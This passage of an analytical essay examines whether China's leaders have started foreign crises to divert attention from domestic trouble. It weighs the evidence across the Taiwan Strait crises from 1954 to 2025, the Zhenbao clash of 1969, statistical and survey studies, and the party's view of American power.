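Still, the leaders did have their own people in mind. Mao complained that the party should have set the whole country the task of liberating Taiwan as soon as the Korean War ended. It was about six months late, he said, and more delay would be a serious political mistake. The historian Chen Jian, in *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001), points to a telegram that the Central Committee sent to Zhou Enlai in late July. In it, the committee named breaking up the treaty as one purpose of the new campaign, but gave more importance to raising the people's political awareness and enthusiasm for building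 socialism.

The telegram is unusually direct evidence of a domestic motive, and it predates the shelling. But it explains the slogan and the newspaper articles better than the shelling itself. The Politburo could have run the campaign without attacking anyone, and capturing the coastal islands had an obvious military use, since the Nationalists were raiding from them. The leaders wanted public enthusiasm, but nothing in the telegram suggests that they feared the public.

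The shelling did not prevent the treaty, which the United States and Taiwan concluded in December 1954, and it may have hurried it along.

### Mao's crisis of 1958

On 23 August 1958 the army began another long bombardment of Jinmen, and also of Mazu, a second large island group. Scholars have made a stronger case for a domestic cause for this crisis than for the other Taiwan crises. The best-known version is in *Useful Adversaries* (1996), by the American political scientist Thomas Christensen.

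Christensen starts from the problem that leaders in any country may believe large sacrifices are needed to meet a distant danger, while the public sees no reason to make them. A conflict with a more visible enemy can persuade people to accept those sacrifices. Christensen thinks President Truman did something like this in the late 1940s, when hostility to the Chinese communists helped him win support for spending on the defence of Europe.

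Mao had long aimed to catch up with the great powers, and by 1958 he wanted to do it quickly and with less dependence on the Soviet Union. Under the Great Leap Forward, peasants had to work longer, consume less and give up their remaining private farming. In this argument, Mao already controlled the population but wanted more from it, and a limited confrontation with the United States would make these demands seem like wartime duties.

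Several facts support the view that domestic politics helped drive the 1958 crisis. The shelling started during a Politburo conference at Beidaihe that endorsed the people's communes and a doubling of steel production. On 5 September Mao told a meeting of senior officials that international tension had its bad side but could mobilise people, particularly the less enthusiastic ones, and so help the Great Leap. The party enrolled vast numbers of peasants in the militia that autumn. Mao also limited the fighting and ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships.

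The argument against Christensen relies on the plans that the armed forces began submitting in January 1958, which by April included a large artillery blockade of Jinmen. These preparations followed several American moves. In March 1957 China learned that the United States would base nuclear-capable Matador missiles on Taiwan. American and Taiwanese forces held exercises that November. In January 1958 there were reports that Washington might extend its commitment to cover Jinmen and other coastal islands, and in March it brought its many military aid agencies in Taiwan under one command.

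Diplomacy was failing as well. Zhou had offered Taiwan "peaceful unification" in 1955 without result. Talks between the American and Chinese ambassadors in Geneva broke off in December 1957, after Washington replaced its ambassador with a more junior official. Mao told the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, that the attack should deal with Chiang directly and the Americans indirectly. On 25 August he said its main goal was to test American resolve.

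For these reasons Fravel argues that the Great Leap explains only the timing of the 1958 crisis. But the January date of the military plans is weaker evidence than it looks, because at a conference in Nanning that month Mao was already attacking colleagues for having held back economic growth. The plans for the campaign and the plans for the strait developed side by side. The list of grievances from 1957 is stronger evidence against a purely domestic explanation, because it dates from before anyone was talking about communes.

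The American intervention in Lebanon may also explain the timing. Marines landed on 15 July, and within days Mao ordered preparations to start shelling Jinmen before the end of the month, saying that China should support the Arabs with more than words. On 27 July he wrote to Peng that he had been unable to sleep and wanted to wait. If he had kept to the first date, the shelling would have begun weeks before the Beidaihe conference. Mao seems to have been looking for a good moment, and the crisis in the Middle East gave him one before the communes did. His September speech shows that he saw the benefit at home, but he gave it nearly two weeks after the crisis began.

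The way the crisis ended also suggests that Mao wanted more than a mobilised population, because he cared who held Jinmen. He came to think that Washington might press Chiang to abandon the coastal islands. China would have gained territory, but Taiwan would have lost its last physical link with the mainland, and the world could more easily have treated the two as separate countries. So Mao let the Nationalists keep the islands. He had Jinmen shelled only on odd-numbered days, and from 1961 until 1979 the shells carried leaflets.

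### Unrest at home and quiet in the strait

China's worst years of disorder did not bring another crisis over Taiwan. In 1962 the party only prepared to resist an invasion. During the Cultural Revolution it fought India in 1967 and the Soviet Union in 1969 but attempted nothing comparable against Taiwan. After the 1989 protests it left the strait alone for six years.

According to Fravel, this was because American support for Taiwan was declining. After 1963, the United States made no large delivery of fighters to Taiwan for three decades. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, it agreed not to challenge the Chinese view that there is one China and promised to eventually withdraw its forces from the island. It opened full diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979. In August 1982, after a dispute over the possible sale of advanced fighters, it agreed to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan over time.

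American policy fits the pattern of crises in the strait much better than unrest in China does, though not perfectly. The number of American troops on Taiwan rose again from 1965, but China did not respond with a crisis. The troops were there to support the war in Vietnam, which presumably made them less alarming, though that explanation depends on some knowledge of how China perceived them.

### The missile tests of 1995–96

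Taiwan was becoming a democracy in the early 1990s, and Beijing had no means of stopping it. Taiwanese politicians could now argue in public for independence, and support for it rose from 8 per cent in 1989 to 27 per cent in 1994. President Lee Teng-hui also began to seek wider recognition abroad and was willing to accept other countries having diplomatic relations with both Taipei and Beijing. In a May 1994 interview he said that Taiwan had to be a country for the Taiwanese.

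China's leaders suspected that Washington was encouraging Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, the largest arms package since 1979. In 1994 the Clinton administration relaxed its rules on contacts with Taiwanese officials, and a member of the cabinet visited Lee in his office. In April 1995 Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, assured the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would not fit with the unofficial relationship between Washington and Taipei. A month later President Clinton approved one. In June Lee spoke at Cornell University, where he had studied, and repeatedly referred to "the Republic of China on Taiwan".

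China fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan in July 1995 and held more tests and exercises in the following months. In March 1996, as Taiwan prepared for its first direct presidential election, missiles landed near its two largest ports. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. President Lee Teng-hui won the election with 54 per cent of the vote.

These events are enough to explain China's anger, but whether they also explain the missile launches depends partly on another succession, then under way in Beijing. Deng Xiaoping was ninety and had not appeared in public since early 1994. His chosen successor, Jiang Zemin, chaired the Central Military Commission but had never served in the army.

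Jiang had also taken a personal risk over Taiwan in January 1995, when he made a conciliatory eight-point proposal that suggested talks on ending hostilities and said Chinese should not fight Chinese. The visa made him and Qian look naive. Hong Kong publications reported that senior officers blamed them for being soft, and some scholars argue that Jiang accepted the generals' demands because he would need their support after Deng's death. Andrew Scobell, whose book treats the 1979 war as part of a succession struggle, also gives considerable weight to the army's hawkishness in the Taiwan Strait case.

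The F-16 sale is the best argument for this view. It changed the military balance more than a visa did, yet China did not fire missiles in response. Deng was still active in 1992 and could risk restraint, while Jiang perhaps could not. A new leader may also have more reason than an old revolutionary to fear being accused of losing Taiwan.

But the presidential visit was a different kind of provocation from the fighter sale. The sale strengthened defences that China had to live with anyway, while the visit suggested that Washington might come to treat Taiwan as a state. The visit also came after three years of similar steps and directly contradicted what Christopher had just said. Civilian leaders had their own reasons to want a strong response, so the generals did not need to force one on them. Much of the evidence for army pressure comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has produced a document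 in which Jiang ties the tests to his own position.

The timing of the tests does not match the party's calendar either. Deng died in February 1997 and the next party congress met that September, both after the tests had ended. The most threatening missiles flew in the two weeks before Taiwan's election and stopped when it was over. Taiwan's domestic politics therefore best explains the dates. Jiang's weakness may have made the response larger than it would have been under Deng, which is roughly what Fravel's idea of a magnified threat would predict. But Fravel does not make that claim for 1995–96 and refers instead to Taiwan's democratisation and American policy.

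### Two crises that did not happen

In July 1999 Lee told Deutsche Welle, a German broadcaster, that relations across the strait were "a special state-to-state relationship" and that Taiwan therefore did not need to declare independence. The Chinese army's newspaper warned that China would not stand by while even an inch of territory broke away.

The Clinton administration quickly distanced itself from Lee. On 13 July the State Department reaffirmed the one-China policy and repeated Clinton's earlier statement that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Clinton then spoke to Jiang by telephone for half an hour and sent officials to Beijing and Taipei, and China did not use force.

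Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, said in August 2002 that there was one country on each side of the strait. China again condemned the remark, and Washington again responded within days, saying that it did not support independence. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, repeated this in Beijing at the end of the month. The *People's Daily* reported the American position, which suggests that the leadership wanted readers to know that Chen lacked American support.

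The party had good reason to worry about unrest in both 1999 and 2002. In April 1999 about ten thousand followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement gathered outside the leadership's compound in Beijing, and the government banned the movement less than two weeks after Lee's interview. In the spring of 2002 laid-off workers held large protests in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang, and Jiang was about to hand over the party leadership. If unrest or a succession made China likely to use force over Taiwan, it would have been likely to do so in either year, since Taiwan's presidents had also given it an occasion.

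Fravel attributes the restraint to the American statements. Two cases can't prove that, and other conditions had also changed since 1995. In 1999 China was trying to join the World Trade Organization and needed an agreement with Washington. In 2002 the two governments were cooperating after the attacks of September 2001. Lee and Chen had also only spoken, whereas in 1995 the United States itself had acted. But a government that wanted a conflict for domestic reasons would have had little reason to accept American reassurance, as China did in both years.

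### What set off the exercises since 2022

China resumed large shows of force around Taiwan in August 2022, when its army fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters, some of them over the island. If the tests of 1995–96 count as a use of force, so does this. Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy* describes the exercise of December 2025 as the sixth major round since then. Each of the six came shortly after a political event.

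| Date | Exercise | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | No formal name | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai Ing-wen met Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, in California |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | Lai Ching-te took office as president |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai gave his first National Day speech |
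| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Washington announced $11.1 billion in arms sales; Japan's prime minister had suggested that an attack on Taiwan could draw in Tokyo |

These events do not explain China's actions equally well. Pelosi's visit broke with recent practice, since it was the first by a speaker in twenty-five years. An inauguration is scheduled in advance and a National Day speech happens every year, so China could have ignored either. China seems to have had a general policy of pressure since 2022 and to have used such events as occasions to apply it, rather as Mao prepared an attack in 1958 and then looked for a moment to launch it.

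China's stated reasons for its exercises are about Taiwan and foreign interference. A spokesman for the Eastern Theatre Command, which would lead a war over Taiwan, called the December 2025 exercise a warning to separatists and external forces. The Chinese military also publicised it at home with dramatic posters, so the government wanted its own people to notice.

### Do any of the exercises reflect trouble in China?

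Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, told parliament that China's December 2025 drills were partly meant to turn public anger in China over the economy and social disorder into nationalism, according to *Taiwan says China's war games sought to undermine global support*, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The Bureau put more weight on another aim, discouraging other democracies from supporting Taiwan. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said the drills defended sovereignty and territorial integrity.

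The Bureau may have sources it can't reveal, but its government also benefits if people believe that the threat comes from the party's failures and not from anything Taiwan did. The timing gives the Bureau's claim little support. China's property slump and weak consumer spending had lasted for years by then, so they can't explain why the army acted in the last days of December, but the arms sale that Washington had announced eleven days earlier can.

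The protests of November 2022 offer a better test, because they were sudden. Crowds in several cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, and some people called for Xi to step down. It was the most open challenge to the party since 1989. The army held a one-day drill around Taiwan on 25 December, citing American and Taiwanese provocation, but the next major exercise came only in April 2023, after Tsai's meeting with McCarthy. The government policed the protests and then dropped the restrictions.

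Lokmat Times' *China's internal military turmoil drives escalation around Taiwan* (2026) repeats a report from The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by Falun Gong practitioners and hostile to the party. In that report, unnamed analysts suggest that China held the December 2025 drills partly to hide the effects of its purge of senior officers. Xi had just appointed Yang Zhibin to head the Eastern Theatre Command, which the purge had hit especially hard. The source is weak, but the claim is somewhat plausible, since a new commander might well want to show that his forces could still operate, and Xi might have wanted to check. Either motive would be a reason to hold an exercise, but hardly a sign that the party feared for its rule.

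In 2026 the purge reached more senior figures, and for most of the year China held no major exercise aimed at Taiwan. It held none after Trump and Xi met in the spring, although its navy and air force carried out four joint patrols around the island in May, an unusually high number, according to QOSHE's *China’s Navy Is Shifting Pressure Beyond the Taiwan Strait* (2026), a repost of an article in The Diplomat. In July the army held two days of live firing off Dongshan, on the Fujian coast, a day after talks between the American and Chinese foreign ministers, according to DCNews' *China face exerciţii militare cu muniţie reală în Strâmtoarea Taiwan*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) thought China was trying to make a wider range of operations routine, which would let it apply pressure without a trigger.

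The biggest deployment of the year came in early November. Taiwan counted 49 Chinese military aircraft near the island in one day, the most so far in 2026, as El Español's *China despliega más de cien buques en el Pacífico* (2026) reports. China had more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region, with the aircraft carrier Liaoning east of the Philippines. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the naval force was larger than in Justice Mission 2025 and had simulated attacks on cities, according to Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). Beijing announced no exercise and said only that the carrier was on routine training.

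Analysts disagree about what this was. UA.News' *Analysts suggest China may be practicing Taiwan isolation* reports that two Washington research organisations, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, think the army may have been rehearsing how to cut Taiwan off from its partners. The organisations point to ships from three regional commands gathering between Taiwan and the American base on Guam. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also in Washington, Yang (2026) thinks there was probably no single coordinated exercise but several overlapping operations.

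The Taiwanese officials said the November deployment was meant to put pressure on Taiwan and other governments before a series of international meetings, including a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen where Xi and Trump expected to meet. A foreign intelligence source added that China usually drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. Neither explanation involves domestic politics, and Beijing can hardly have meant to rally the public with an exercise it did not announce. The deployment could still have helped Xi test the officers who had replaced the ones he removed, since it required three commands to work together far from the coast.

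## Does China start conflicts to distract people from trouble at home?

China has probably never started a war mainly to distract its people. The 1969 ambush of Soviet troops on Zhenbao Island comes closest, but the Soviet threat was a bigger reason for it. There is better evidence that Chinese leaders have sometimes picked highly public but limited quarrels with the United States when powerful people at home were unhappy with them.

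### Whom a leader might want to distract

A diversion may be aimed at a leader's colleagues as well as the public. The political scientist Jack Levy's broad 1989 definition of diversion, which Powell (2014) repeats in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, is the use of force for domestic political purposes. This covers a leader who wants to be popular so that his colleagues hesitate to remove him, and he might start a conflict even when there is no public unrest.

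A leader who starts a conflict to distract the public needs a suitable opponent, and Fravel (2023), in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war*, thinks China lacks one. China could easily beat the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where Manila beached a naval ship to support its claim, but the Chinese public would expect that and be unimpressed. Taiwan matters far more to the public, but a failed attack on it could bring the leader down. This argument is good for wars but weaker for exercises, patrols and angry press conferences, which the public can see and the government can stop when it likes.

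Governments can deal with discontent without starting a conflict. In *Diversionary War*, Oakes (2012) weighs foreign conflict against political and economic concessions to the opposition, and China's leaders also have police and censors. Evidence that they were in trouble at home therefore doesn't by itself show that they used force to distract people from it.

### What the statistics show

*China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (Johnston, 1998) is the earliest test on Chinese data. It used a standard dataset of disputes in which at least one state threatened, displayed or used force, and compared China's disputes with measures of domestic unrest from a year earlier. The model accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation, and each measure in it was statistically significant.

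That result is much less informative than it looks. The 29 per cent measures how closely unrest and disputes moved together, and it would be the same whether unrest led to more disputes or to fewer. The protest data stop in 1982, which leaves only about thirty yearly observations. Johnston also found that the weight of military spending in China's national power accounted for 24 per cent of the variation, so unrest was not the only factor related to disputes. He warns that his data include disputes started by either side. A bad year at home could produce more disputes because neighbours took advantage of it.

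Johnston's figures for the early 1990s fit the theory badly. Just after the Tiananmen protests, when the party had an obvious reason to want a distraction, China got into fewer new disputes a year than any other major power or India. He cautions that China's rate is based on only three disputes.

A later study, Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* by the political scientist Erin Baggott Carter, makes the best statistical case that China does provoke foreign disputes to distract from trouble at home. Carter argues that leaders do this to protect themselves from the elite. In her account, Deng Xiaoping made the stock market a way to reward loyal officials, who could buy shares in state companies cheaply before the companies went public. When the market falls, these officials lose money and may turn against the leader. He then starts a dispute with a foreign country,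 the public rallies behind him, and his popularity makes rivals more reluctant to try to remove him.

Carter coded more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010, using some 10,000 pages of sources. When the Shanghai index fell by 5 to 15 per cent, as it did in about three months of every year, China was twice as likely to start a dispute. She estimates that attempts to distract the public may account for as much as 40 per cent of the conflict China initiated with the United States. The *People's Daily* wrote more warmly about the party's relations with the masses at such times. In the month after a diversionary dispute, China's diplomacy with Washington quadrupled, nearly all of it in private.

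Her main example is 2010, when the index lost a third of its value between January and July. In March, Chinese officials gave American policymakers a long presentation on China's rights in the South China Sea. The editor of the nationalist *Global Times* told the American ambassador, Jon Huntsman, not to worry, because the belligerence was needed to satisfy the Chinese people. Huntsman told Washington to expect China to "stomp around and carry a small stick". In July the market steadied, and China resumed military exchanges and accepted an invitation for President Hu Jintao to visit Washington.

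Evidence like the editor's remark is rare on this subject, although this remark came from a journalist, not a leader. But China also had foreign reasons to be angry that spring. The Obama administration had announced a large arms sale to Taiwan in January, and the president had met the Dalai Lama in February. Carter controls for conflict in earlier months, which only partly addresses this problem. Her estimate of 40 per cent also depends on the assumption that the extra disputes after a market fall were diversionary, because no dataset records leaders' motives.

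Even if Carter is right, her finding is poor evidence that trouble at home would lead China to start a war. It is mostly about hostile statements and diplomatic snubs, and she stresses that Beijing had no interest in escalating these disputes beyond sabre-rattling.

Research on other countries is mixed. *Diversionary Escalation*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, uses 1.8 million incidents that international monitors recorded in eastern Ukraine between 2015 and 2022, and finds that Moscow used violence by its separatist proxies to draw attention away from protests in Russia. Russia already had a low-level war under way there, which it could easily escalate or scale back. China has no such war, though its patrols and exercises around Taiwan might serve the same purpose.

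By contrast, *Getting Along or Getting Ahead?* (Amarasinghe and Baragwanath 2025) finds that good economic news makes governments more aggressive, though mostly verbally. It covers 18,330 pairs of countries from 2001 to 2019 and uses changes in world commodity prices that made some countries suddenly richer. The result may not apply to China, which buys far more raw materials than it sells, but it is a reason to doubt that a shrinking economy generally makes governments more aggressive.

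### Bad years without a war

In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Fravel tested the theory on two wars that it should easily explain, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. The Argentine generals were unpopular and the economy was failing, so they had good reason to want a distraction. Fravel found little support for the theory in either case. Two cases can't show that leaders never start wars to distract their people, but they cast doubt on the examples that people usually give.

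The theory that leaders start conflicts to distract people from trouble at home is least able to explain the times when China's leaders faced such trouble and did not start one. After the 1989 crackdown, Deng called for China to be "calm, calm, and more calm" abroad. Between 1990 and 1992, China normalised relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam, and it also made border agreements.

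The Chinese stock market crash of 2015 was a good test of Carter's version of the theory. The Shanghai index fell by almost 45 per cent between June and the following February. Fravel points out that China started no violent crisis and concentrated on steadying its markets. Carter predicts quarrels rather than violence, so this doesn't fully answer him. But Xi Jinping also made a state visit to Washington that September, in the middle of the crash, which would be odd if he needed a public fight with the Americans. One reason may be that different people were losing money. In 2011 only 9 per cent of Chinese households owned shares in Shanghai, while in 2015 many of the angry investors were ordinary people.

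### Zhenbao Island, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri river that the Russians call Damansky. A larger battle followed on 15 March. In April the Chinese party held its Ninth Congress, which named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as Mao's successor and ended the most radical phase of the Cultural Revolution.

Mao's motives matter here because he, not local officers, decided on the ambush. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) note that Mao authorised the clashes with India in 1967 and the Soviet Union in 1969, even though army units were fighting one another inside China during these years.

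The party historian Li Danhui argues that Mao approved the ambush to unite the party and end the radical phase at the congress. This is plausible because Mao needed a way to stop the attacks on party officials without admitting a mistake, and a Soviet attack on the border would have given him one.

Fravel replies that a leader who wanted a diversion would have acted when the disorder was worst, a year or two earlier. In 1967, for example, Mao was ordering the army to put down unrest in many provinces. But Li's claim is about how Mao ended the campaign, and Mao was probably not ready to end it in 1967. Much of the army was also busy separating factions at home, so it would have been a very bad time to attack a nuclear power. Fravel's objection therefore counts against the ordinary theory of diversion, but only partly against Li's claim.

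His stronger point is that Mao had good reason to fear the Soviet Union. Moscow had doubled its troops on China's northern border, and patrols were skirmishing along the Amur and Ussuri. In August 1968 Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow claimed the right to intervene in other socialist states. China was one of them, and its leaders had been quarrelling with Moscow for a decade. Mao could see a threat to his own rule, but it came from the Soviet army rather than the Chinese public.

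The Soviet threat explains why Mao wanted to attack Soviet troops better than it explains why he did so in March 1969. The Soviet build-up had gone on for years, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia was six months old. The party congress that April could explain the timing, but so could the weather. Soldiers could walk to the islands while the river was frozen, and patrols tended to clash in winter.

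To decide between these explanations, historians would need a record from before March in which Mao or his staff connected the ambush with the congress. Without one, the most reasonable view is that the Soviet build-up caused the ambush and that the congress may have affected its date.

If Li is right, the case still differs from what most people mean by diversion, because Mao's personal authority was at its height and he was trying to end disorder that he had started himself. He was also taking a great risk. The Soviet Union responded with threats so serious that senior Chinese leaders left Beijing that autumn for fear of a nuclear strike.

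China's other foreign conflict of those years, in Vietnam, is easier to explain. China sent troops to help North Vietnam in 1965, and their number peaked in 1967, during the worst of the Cultural Revolution's disorder. Fravel traces China's support for Hanoi back to 1950 and attributes the increase to American escalation and to competition with Moscow for influence among communist governments.

### Would the Chinese public reward a fight?

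Diversion only makes sense if a leader expects the public to reward him for it. Several teams have tested whether the public would, using survey experiments in which people read randomly assigned versions of a story and then give their opinions. Chinese respondents may be careful about criticising their government, but they should be about equally careful whichever version they read, so comparing the groups can still show how the story affected their opinions.

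The most direct test is Alkon and Logan's *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* (2025). They reasoned that if discontent makes people want a tougher foreign policy, then reminding them of the coronavirus or the economic slowdown should make them more hawkish. They showed Chinese respondents multimedia material on both subjects. The material had strong effects, but it did not change respondents' foreign policy preferences, and this held across hundreds of versions of the analysis. The study can't rule out that leaders wrongly expect a conflict to rally the public.

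Other experiments ask what happens when a leader backs down. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran a survey in 2015 about an imaginary conflict with Japan. They gave people different justifications for a concession:

- China would use economic sanctions instead of force
- China is a peaceful nation
- a conflict would harm China's development
- the United Nations had offered to mediate
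- the United States had made military threats

The first four raised approval of the leader above what he got for simply conceding. American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists. So a Chinese leader has several ways out of a crisis, and an American threat would remove some of them.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, one with a hypothetical scenario and one that reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government doesn't carry out. However, in Li and Chen's (2018) experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, empty threats and commitments substantially reduced approval of the government, because people worried about China's international reputation.

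These results are compatible if the public distinguishes specific promises from general tough talk. A leader who wanted to look tough with little political risk would then complain loudly, avoid saying exactly what he would do, and drop the matter later. This is close to the behaviour that Carter describes in 2010, and it falls far short of starting a war.

The government can also calm the public. Kai Quek and Samuel Chan found that official persuasion made Chinese citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival even when it did not change how they felt, though it worked less well on the most patriotic, according to the summary in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*. This supports Fravel's view that the party needs diversions less than most governments do because it has other ways to manage public opinion.

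Chinese public support for using force seems to depend partly on whether force looks likely to work. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found, in surveys from June 2022 and June 2023, that Russia's invasion had slightly increased support for using force, including against Taiwan. Information about Western military aid to Ukraine reduced that effect.

One common test for diversion is whether the government publicised the crisis at home. Silence is good evidence against diversion, but publicity is only weak evidence for it, because leaders may also publicise a crisis to influence foreigners. In 2012, China took Scarborough Shoal, a reef, from Philippine control. Chubb (2026) reconstructs that crisis in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* and argues that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter Philippine resistance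 by making its threats more convincing. An earlier article, *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, likewise criticises scholars for treating explanations such as mobilising supporters and signalling to foreigners as rivals when both can be true.

### Would a weakening China lash out?

As China's economy slowed, many Americans began to expect trouble. In August 2023 President Joe Biden called China's economic problems a "ticking time bomb" and suggested that its leaders might do bad things as a result. Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that Beijing might turn to more aggressive nationalism and speed up its efforts to unify with Taiwan. The scholars Michael Beckley and Hal Brands expected slower growth to lead China to expand, with nationalism as "a crutch for a wounded regime".

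Beckley and Brands also argue that a power whose rise is stalling will grab what it can before it gets weaker. This is preventive war on a large scale. The argument does not depend on diversion, so evidence about public opinion does not count against it.

Fravel quotes these predictions to disagree with them. He notes that Robert Blackwill and Kurt Campbell, two American foreign-policy experts, had already suggested in 2015 that Xi might escalate disputes with Japan or in the South China Sea for the same reason. He agrees that weakness makes China more dangerous, but thinks this is because its leaders become more sensitive to foreign challenges, as he had argued about 1962. Chinese analysts call this danger "internal troubles, external aggression".

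Fravel's recent example is September 2012, when Japan's government bought three of the Senkaku Islands from their private owner. China started regular patrols in the waters around them, allowed anti-Japanese protests in many cities and froze high-level contacts for several years. The party was about to change its leaders, and Fravel thinks Beijing saw the purchase as an attempt to exploit the transition. Japan's government said it wanted to keep the islands from Tokyo's nationalist governor, who had been planning to buy them.

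The 2012 quarrel over the Senkakus fits poorly with Carter's criteria for a diversion, although the party had both a succession and the scandal over the fallen Politburo member Bo Xilai to distract people from. She expects a diversionary quarrel to fade within a few months of the domestic crisis, but the patrols around the Senkakus went on for years after Xi took over.

Fravel's theory is hard to test because Chinese leaders nearly always have some problem at home, so almost any hard reaction can be put down to insecurity. Testing it requires comparing how China reacted to similar provocations in better and worse times. If Fravel is right, other governments can do a good deal to avoid a conflict by not pressing China when it is weak, but if Haass is right that China is looking for a distraction, they can do very little.

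Pottinger and Turpin disagree with both. Following the historian Geoffrey Blainey, they argue that leaders start wars when they are optimistic about winning, which would make a confident China more dangerous than a troubled one. They also argue that US restraint could make Xi more optimistic.

### China's behaviour from 2023 to 2026

By official figures, China's economy grew about 5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, roughly half its pace in the 2000s, and property prices kept falling. A slowdown like this causes unrest. Campante, Chor and Li found in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* that the places hit hardest when exports slowed in 2013–15 had significantly more strikes, and that officials there put more emphasis on keeping order. Those officials responded with domestic measures, as the national government did after the Covid protests of 2022.

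China's behavior abroad since 2023 has been mixed, but it doesn't look like a search for a fight. China ended its standoff with India in 2024. Each of its named exercises around Taiwan followed a political event there or in Washington. The incident that looks most like lashing out was at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024, when Chinese coast guard crews boarded Philippine supply boats and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. But that dispute was about whether the Philippines could repair and supply its grounded ship, and within weeks the two governments had agreed on an arrangement for deliveries. This is what one would expect from Fravel's theory of declining claims, and China's economic troubles aren't needed to explain it.

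The purge of the army is a clearer test, because the dates are known and Carter predicted that purges would lead Xi to seek distractions abroad more often than his predecessors did. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. The party suspended Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, in November 2024. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and into Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

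Beijing mostly turned to diplomacy after these cases. Xi met Biden in San Francisco a few weeks after Li's removal, and met Trump within two weeks of He's expulsion and again in the spring after Zhang's fall. After Miao's suspension, Taiwan reported an unusually large Chinese naval deployment, but Beijing did not announce it. The December 2025 exercise was public and came ten weeks after He's expulsion, which makes it the best candidate for Carter's theory, but it also followed the American arms sale to Taiwan.

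Summits are scheduled for their own reasons, and Xi had trade reasons to want these. The army may also have been unable to do much while its commanders were disappearing. The purges do not prove that Xi is afraid, either. A leader may remove his most senior generals because he suspects them of plotting, or simply because he is strong enough to do it.

Fravel's idea that insecurity makes China touchier fits the evidence a little better than the idea that China starts conflicts as a distraction. In 2016, when its leadership was arguably more secure, China held no exercise over Tsai Ing-wen's inauguration comparable to that of May 2024. When Japan's prime minister spoke about Taiwan in November 2025, Beijing told its citizens to avoid travelling to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. But there were no mass street protests like those of 2012, which a government trying to rally the public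 could easily have encouraged. However, China's navy and air force are now far stronger than in 2016, and a government with more ships will use them more often whether or not it feels insecure.

If Pottinger and Turpin are right, it is hard to predict how the purges would affect a future war. Losing so many experienced commanders ought to make Xi less confident about invading Taiwan. But the officers who replaced them have seen what happened to their predecessors and may be slow to tell him if they think an invasion would fail.

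## When has the party treated American power as a threat to its rule, and how did it respond?

Of the four clearest cases outside Taiwan, the party used force only in Korea in 1950, when a US-led army was approaching China's border. Even then, fear for its own rule was probably a secondary reason. After the protests of 1989, and again as the internet spread, its leaders saw a more direct danger to the party, but they tightened control at home and avoided a fight abroad. Since about 2012 they have built up China's nuclear forces, though scholars disagree about whether the aim is to protect the party's rule or the country's ability to retaliate.

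| Episode | What leaders feared | Best evidence of fear for party rule | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | US troops on the border, and bolder opponents at home | Mao's telegram of 13 October 1950 | Force |
| After the 1989 protests | Western efforts to end communist rule without war | Deng's speeches and talks in 1989 | Accommodation abroad, control at home |
| The internet, from 2013 | Foreign ideas, organised protest and US spying | Document No. 9 and Xi's speech of August 2013 | Censorship and domestic technology |
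| Nuclear build-up, from about 2012 | US hostility to the party, or the loss of China's deterrent | Mostly indirect | Arms |

The party was most careful with foreign governments in 1989, when it came closest to losing power, so the kind of threat seems to have mattered more than its size. Mao could send soldiers to stop an American army, but soldiers are little use against foreign broadcasts or websites.

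### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. In mid-September, American-led forces landed at Inchon and began driving the invaders back towards the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas.

The Chinese party had governed for less than a year and had good reasons to avoid a war. In December 1949 Mao had told Stalin that China needed three to five years of peace to restore its economy and stabilise the country, according to a transcript in the Cold War International History Project's *The Cold War in Asia* (1995). Mao also said that the party had not yet freed China's culture and economy from foreign influence, and that Americans had the leading role among the foreigners running cultural and educational organisations.

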